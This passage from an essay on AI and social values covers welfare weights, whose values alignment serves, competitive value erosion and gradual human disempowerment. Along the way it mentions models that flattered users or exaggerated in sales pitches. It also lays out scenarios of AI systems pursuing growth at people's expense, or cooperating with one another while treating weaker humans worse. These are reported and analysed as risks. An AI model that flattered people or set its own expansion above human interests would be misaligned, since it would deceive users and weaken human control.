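Kasy writes the effect of a small change on social welfare as

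dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ,

where dVᵢ is person i's gain or loss and ωᵢ is how much society cares about another unit for that person. Suppose an algorithm that matches unemployed people to jobs gains a shareholder €5 and loses a poor jobseeker €3. With equal weights, this is an improvement of 2. If a euro matters twice as much for the jobseeker, it is a loss of 1. The weights also work in reverse, because one can infer from a society's policies whose interests count most.

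Kasy wants the people affected by AI systems to share control of the systems' objectives and of the "means of prediction", his term for the data and computers needed to pursue them. He doesn't expect companies to share control voluntarily, since they mostly maximise profit, so he looks to unions, journalists, courts and legislators instead.

He also explains why giving each person rights over her own data isn't enough. If patients sell their medical records to an insurer, each seller gains from the payment, but the insurer learns which traits predict a disease. It then charges more to everyone who has those traits, including people who sold nothing, and only a collective decision can prevent that.

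Democratic control would change who sets the weights, but a majority could still give a minority's values very little weight. Kasy's formula allows a large enough gain for some people to outweigh a loss to others. Anyone who thinks certain losses are unacceptable will want rights that also limit what voters can decide.

Kasy thinks that choosing a better objective would not always be enough, because nobody can measure everything that matters. He suggests that in many settings people should avoid powerful optimisers altogether, much as employers often avoid large bonuses.

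Researchers who work on aligning AI with human values have paid little attention to whose values they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject:

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
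| Used utility maximisation | 87% |
| Did not name a group whose values AI should follow | 91% |

These figures probably overstate how uniform the field is. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited at least one of four influential works, all closely tied to training models on human preferences, so preferences were very likely to dominate. The sample also ends in 2024. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 89% of the time on whether it treated values as measurable, 75% on whether it defined them, and only 54% on whether it recognised one basic value or several.

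Even a much smaller majority would still matter. A developer who doesn't say whose preferences she is using has made a political choice without telling anyone, and people who disagree with it have little to object to.

### Paying companies for flourishing

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the objectives of companies as well as those of AI systems. AI intermediaries would negotiate for large groups of customers and pay suppliers according to their measured contribution to the customers' flourishing, as the customers themselves understand it. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed healthy and energetic, whereas today it can profit from people who pay every month and never come.

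This is the most ambitious version of the pricing strategy. It could also give customers some of the bargaining power they lack individually, since a company can more easily ignore one dissatisfied user than an intermediary acting for thousands. As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues suggest higher taxes on business that harms people or has little to do with their wellbeing, but a government would need a similar assessment to know what to tax.

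One objection is that measured flourishing is also a proxy. If the gym's income depended on how energetic its members said they felt, it could recruit people who were already fit, discourage anyone with a chronic illness and send the survey just after a good class. It would also neglect anything the survey didn't measure, as the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example neglected discussion.

Edelman and colleagues try to reduce this problem with what they call thick models of value, which restrict what counts as a value. In one existing method, an AI interviewer asks people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice, and filters out slogans and things they want only as a means to something else. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. That is encouraging for asking people what they value, but the study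 didn't test whether anyone can measure how far a gym or a chatbot has helped people live by their values, especially when the supplier's income depends on the answer. Edelman and colleagues list measurement and resistance to manipulation among their open questions.

A flawed measure could still be better than the present one, just as weights of a half did better than none on the recommendation site. But that comparison assumed that the system really improved both, and a supplier that can influence the survey may improve only the answers. An intermediary could reduce the temptation to do this by paying most of the fee as a fixed sum. It could also forbid the gym to turn away people who are ill. This limit would apply however much the gym stood to gain by breaking it.

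## Could AI make the subordination of other values permanent?

An intermediary that catches a gym turning ill people away can rewrite the contract. Some researchers fear that AI will remove this kind of second chance, because competition will punish anyone who tries to put a neglected value back. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022, calls the danger "value erosion". Despite the name, this is mainly a theory of subordination and entrenchment, since nobody has to care less about the value. It rests on four premises:

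- Upholding some value makes a company or country less competitive.
- Competition is intense, so falling behind is costly.
- Competitors that sacrifice the value spread at the expense of those that uphold it.
- The result locks in.

Dafoe suggests that global competition may already be eroding values such as privacy, relative equality, sustainability and competitive markets. He cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for Congress in case anyone proposed breaking up the company. Zuckerberg planned to say that a break-up would weaken a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies. This reasoning fits Dafoe's argument, but the head of a very large company would have a motive to make that claim whether or not it was true.

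Even a small disadvantage can be decisive if it lasts. Suppose firms that protect their customers' privacy have 99% of a market and grow by 5% a year. A firm that sells its customers' data has the other 1% and grows by 8%. After t years, the ratio of its size to that of all the others combined is

(1/99) × (1.08/1.05)ᵗ.

It takes about 163 years to reach half the market. If AI made everyone grow ten times as fast, it would take about 25, which would leave much less time for something like a privacy law or a boycott to stop it.

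### Do values cost anything?

For many products, upholding a value doesn't make a firm less competitive, because buyers want it too. Parents pay more for a safe pushchair, so manufacturers advertise safety. Competition rewards safety less when buyers underestimate a danger. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2% of its buyers chose them. Competition hardly rewards safety at all when the danger falls on strangers. The argument that competition erodes values therefore applies only to the parts of a value that give no one a competitive advantage.

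Competition also explains only some of Dafoe's examples. Governments have reduced privacy for their own reasons, and many people have given it up in exchange for free email.

The intensity of a contest depends on how much a little extra effort changes the chance of winning. The pressure is greatest when rivals are level and almost disappears when one is far ahead. Under the irrelevance result, a seller who can adjust her price may keep her standards however many competitors she has, but a developer racing to build AI first cannot make that adjustment.

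Even then, rivals may not give up everything. Dafoe describes a standard model in which two sides keep raising the risk until one backs down. Under the usual assumptions, each side can expect to give up about a third of the value it places on winning. If leaders thought winning would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, they should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Rational rivals would stop well short of certain disaster, but the risk they accept could still be large. Dafoe adds that real leaders may be overconfident, or may care about beating the other side for its own sake.

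### What if institutions stop needing people?

Most people are richer and freer than their ancestors were, despite two centuries of fierce economic and military competition, which seems to be evidence against the whole argument. Dafoe answers that this may have depended on machines making human labour more productive. Educated, free workers were especially useful, so a country that treated its people well also became stronger. Earlier upheavals were less beneficial, and it isn't obvious that the invention of farming made people's lives better. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, treating people well may no longer make a country stronger.

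In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this into an account of how people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. They think people keep economies and governments serving human interests. People do this explicitly through votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly because these institutions can't run without them. For example, city dwellers can reliably buy coffee without anyone voting for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers earn wages too.

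In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Suppose AI made an economy five times larger but reduced labour's share:

| | Today | Labour's share falls to 20% | Labour's share falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Income from work | 60 | 100 | 25 |

In the middle column, workers earn two thirds more than today but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They use "absolute disempowerment" for people struggling to meet basic needs. In the last column, workers are poorer than today even though the economy is much richer, and AI companies may be bidding against them for land and energy. Taxes or shared ownership could return some of the money to workers, but only if governments still had a reason to arrange it.

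Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public education and voting rights, and with helping South Korea and Taiwan to become democracies. If a government got £80 of every £100 in tax from wages, a long general strike would ruin it. If AI companies paid £90 of every £100 and software ran the tax office, the same strike would do far less damage. Citizens might still have the vote, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

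These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which brings policies that help them replace more. People also stop preparing for work they expect AI to do. If students expect no jobs for translators, they choose other courses and universities close their translation departments. Anyone who later wants human translators will find few to hire, even if the public has preferred them all along.

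Kulveit and colleagues argue that values could also erode through culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could sustain such an ideology without healthy followers and refine it faster than people learned to resist it. This argument is more speculative than the economic one. So far, trials of persuasion and social media feeds have found effects that were either small or mostly faded.

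How far the economic argument applies depends on how AI affects work, which is unsettled. Tawil (2026) suggests in *The AI Labor Debate* that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once.

Needing people's labour has also never been enough to protect them. Slave owners depended on their slaves. Workers gained protection from being able to withhold their labour and from laws that let them do it. Conversely, many countries look after severely disabled people whose labour no employer is seeking. This may be partly because their relatives work and vote, but moral conviction probably plays a part too. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore underrate the explicit protections. They would answer that nobody has yet seen how well those protections work on their own.

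### Would AI inherit the aim of growth?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace the problem to the economy's goal of endless growth. They argue that developers who build advanced AI in such an economy will in effect train it to pursue growth, and that a superintelligent system with that aim might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

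The weak step in this argument is the assumption that AI systems would adopt the economy's aim as their own. Developers don't train models to increase GDP, but they do choose objectives that bring in customers. The models that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches and the flattering version of ChatGPT both suggest that commercial goals can influence how a system behaves. However, a chatbot that flatters people because they reward it has not acquired a desire for economic growth, and the evidence leaves open whether AI systems could come to have one.

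O'Neill and colleagues also compared how satisfying 417 occupations are with how easily machines could do them. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, that pattern weakened or reversed, and the exposed jobs included teaching and therapy. Exposure doesn't mean that anyone will lose their job. But employers decide what to automate mainly by comparing costs, and the meaning a teacher finds in her work affects that comparison only if she accepts lower pay for it.

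Their main remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They recommend the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which combines floors for needs such as health and education with ceilings on environmental damage. To enforce the ceilings, they suggest capping the energy that data centres use or taxing it heavily. They would also turn the main AI companies into collectively owned non-profits, or hand AI development to an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory.

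Like the floors on the recommendation site, caps have the advantage of staying fixed when breaking them becomes more profitable. But two countries that had both stopped pursuing GDP growth could still race to build better weapons, and each would be tempted to exempt its army's data centres from the cap. The international body would have to solve that problem, which is at least as hard as reforming the economy.

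### Can good values copy the winning strategy?

Suppose the firms that protect privacy can foresee how their market will change. They could start selling data like their rival, grow at the same 8%, and keep 99% of the market. Once the competition was over, they could spend their profits on privacy.

AI safety researchers call the general version of this the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can gain resources in all the ways a ruthless one does and differ only in how it finally uses them. On this view, acting on a value can put an agent at a disadvantage, but merely holding it does not, so competitors who don't share the value need not spread.

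The example also shows what is wrong with the plan, since customers whose data the firms sold in the meantime will not get their privacy back. Saving up works for a value such as curing disease, which a richer agent can pursue later on a larger scale. It works badly for honesty, or for a refusal to exploit people, because those values concern how to behave during the contest.

Good agents may have other handicaps. They may want to protect human beings, who are fragile and need food and clean air, while their rivals protect nothing. An AI system that cares what its successors will value has to check each new version, whereas one that doesn't care can copy and alter itself freely. People who delay acting on their values run a similar risk with their own successors. If a company sells data for 25 years, most of the staff who meant to stop will have left, and their replacements will have joined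 when it was already selling data.

Many destructive contests leave every participant worse off. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would usually both prefer smaller arsenals, so both can gain from a treaty if each can check that the other is keeping it. But a competitor that wants growth for its own sake would not gain from a treaty to limit growth, because the treaty would take away the one thing it wants. It might also use up most of what it owned to expand slightly faster, which no agent that hoped to use those resources would do.

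Nobody has built an AI system like that, and profit-seeking companies resemble one only partly at most, because their owners eventually want to spend the money. If such a system did appear, others would have to stop it or restrict its growth. An authority able to do that everywhere would itself be dangerous, because it could suppress rivals, stop experiments and entrench its own values, good or bad. Anyone who proposes to prevent lock-in through central control has to explain how the controllers would lose power when they got something wrong.

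### Can competition produce good values?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questions whether good values are a handicap. In a keynote in December 2025, he argued that human kindness came from competition. Groups that cooperated defeated individuals who didn't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship, and anger at cheats, which kept cooperation going. Societies then turned these feelings into general rules, such as the one against stealing. AI systems that have to deal with one another might develop values that people would recognise.

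He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, but the ocean contains an enormous variety of them. When one species does very well, others gain by adapting to counter it, which limits its advantage.

Millidge is careful to say that cooperation needs the right conditions. The agents must gain from working together, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also have roughly equal power, and a simple example shows why. Two agents each earn 3 in every round in which they cooperate. One that cheats earns 5 in that round, but the two then fight in every later round, which earns the cheat c each time. If p is the chance that there will be another round, cooperating pays when

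p ≥ 2/(5 − c).

If fighting would earn the cheat only 1, cooperation is worthwhile as long as another round is at least 50% likely. If the cheat is strong enough to earn 2.5 by fighting, another round has to be at least 80% likely. If it can earn 3 or more, it has no reason to cooperate, however often the two meet.

Kulveit and colleagues' fear fits this example. As AI systems depend less on people, they lose less from conflict with them, and c rises towards 3.

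AI could upset the other conditions too. Millidge points out that people follow rules against stealing partly because they can't work out every case in which theft would pay. A system that could work this out would not need the rule. AI systems might also merge, which would leave no separate parties to cooperate. But if they stayed separate, they might cooperate much better than people do, because they could inspect each other's reasoning and would forget nothing.

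In the discussion of the Millidge talk, several readers objected that AI systems could trust and help one another while leaving humans out. One noted that companies already keep agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another argued that an agent that cooperates because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits, whereas a friend won't. A defender of the talk conceded that the cooperation need not involve humans. Humans are a discouraging precedent, since they cooperate with one another on a vast scale and keep billions of animals in factory farms. Millidge gives a good reason to expect some kind of morality among AI systems of similar strength, but a poor reason to expect it to cover anyone weaker.

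### What could prevent or reverse it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that slows it down. People who lose from a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. Polanyi's double movement would predict the same, and both accounts give reason to doubt that the market's dominance would become permanent.

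The complaint is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. That is a reason to expect a political fight, but it does not settle who would win. The machine-breakers mostly lost, but later workers won shorter hours and safer factories by going on strike. If strikes are the model, timing matters a great deal, because workers lose leverage once an employer can manage without them.

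Jedlička also thinks different countries will take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate. These differences make a single worldwide outcome less likely and let people see that another arrangement works. But they also maintain competitive pressure, because a country with strict rules may fear falling behind one without them.

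Software is easier to change than most institutions. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within days. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. So a government could still stop a leading company from offering a product, but doing so would be much harder if hospitals, banks and the government's own offices could not operate without it.

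Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason to expect time for correction. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. A drug that AI designs in a week still needs years of clinical trials. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

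If they are right, the data-selling firm's 25 years would be closer to 163. But slow change is also dangerous. Dafoe notes that gradual losses are easier to observe than sudden disasters but may never attract enough attention. Organisations that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to give it up.

The obstacles that slow AI down often protect other values. Clinical trials delay drugs but also protect patients. Professional rules keep AI out of some legal work, but they also give clients somebody to hold responsible. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions rather than preserve every such obstacle, for example by finding out whether drug testing could be faster. They also want to make society better able to absorb shocks. Reforms of this kind have to be judged case by case, because each could remove a pointless delay or the last defence of a value, and companies that would profit from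 speed have a financial interest in the decision.

### How could anyone tell?

Entrenchment would show on occasions when the pressure lifts or somebody tries to reverse course:

| Occasion | Evidence for entrenchment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A company gains a clear lead, or its rivals accept a common rule | It still doesn't restore the safeguards it said competition had forced it to drop | It restores them, at some cost to itself |
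| Voters back a law that would reduce AI companies' profits | Companies repeatedly block it or ignore it | It passes, and the government enforces it |
| Wages provide a shrinking share of tax revenue | Governments respond less to workers than they used to | Workers win about as often as before |
| A public service tries to bring back human staff | It can't find trained people or run its systems without AI | It manages within a few months |
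| AI agents deal with people who can't retaliate | They treat them worse than they treat equals | They treat them just as well |

None of these would be conclusive alone. A company might leave out a safeguard because it had sincerely changed its mind, and voters might turn against a law for good reasons. A fall in labour's share of income would make Kulveit and colleagues' theory more relevant but wouldn't confirm it, because the theory is about what governments do next.

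Oil-dependent countries offer an imperfect preview of government with AI, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Several are harsh autocracies, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, still is one. If the comparison holds, the strength of institutions before the new revenue arrives matters a great deal. But oil companies still need people to guard the wells, and a government with AI might not need human guards.

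Researchers can test how reversible a change is before a crisis occurs. A hospital could run one ward without its AI systems for a week each year, with extra staff standing by, and record what went wrong. If the nurses coped, the hospital could still choose how much to use AI. A decline in their performance from year to year would show that the hospital was losing that choice, early enough for experienced staff to train new ones.
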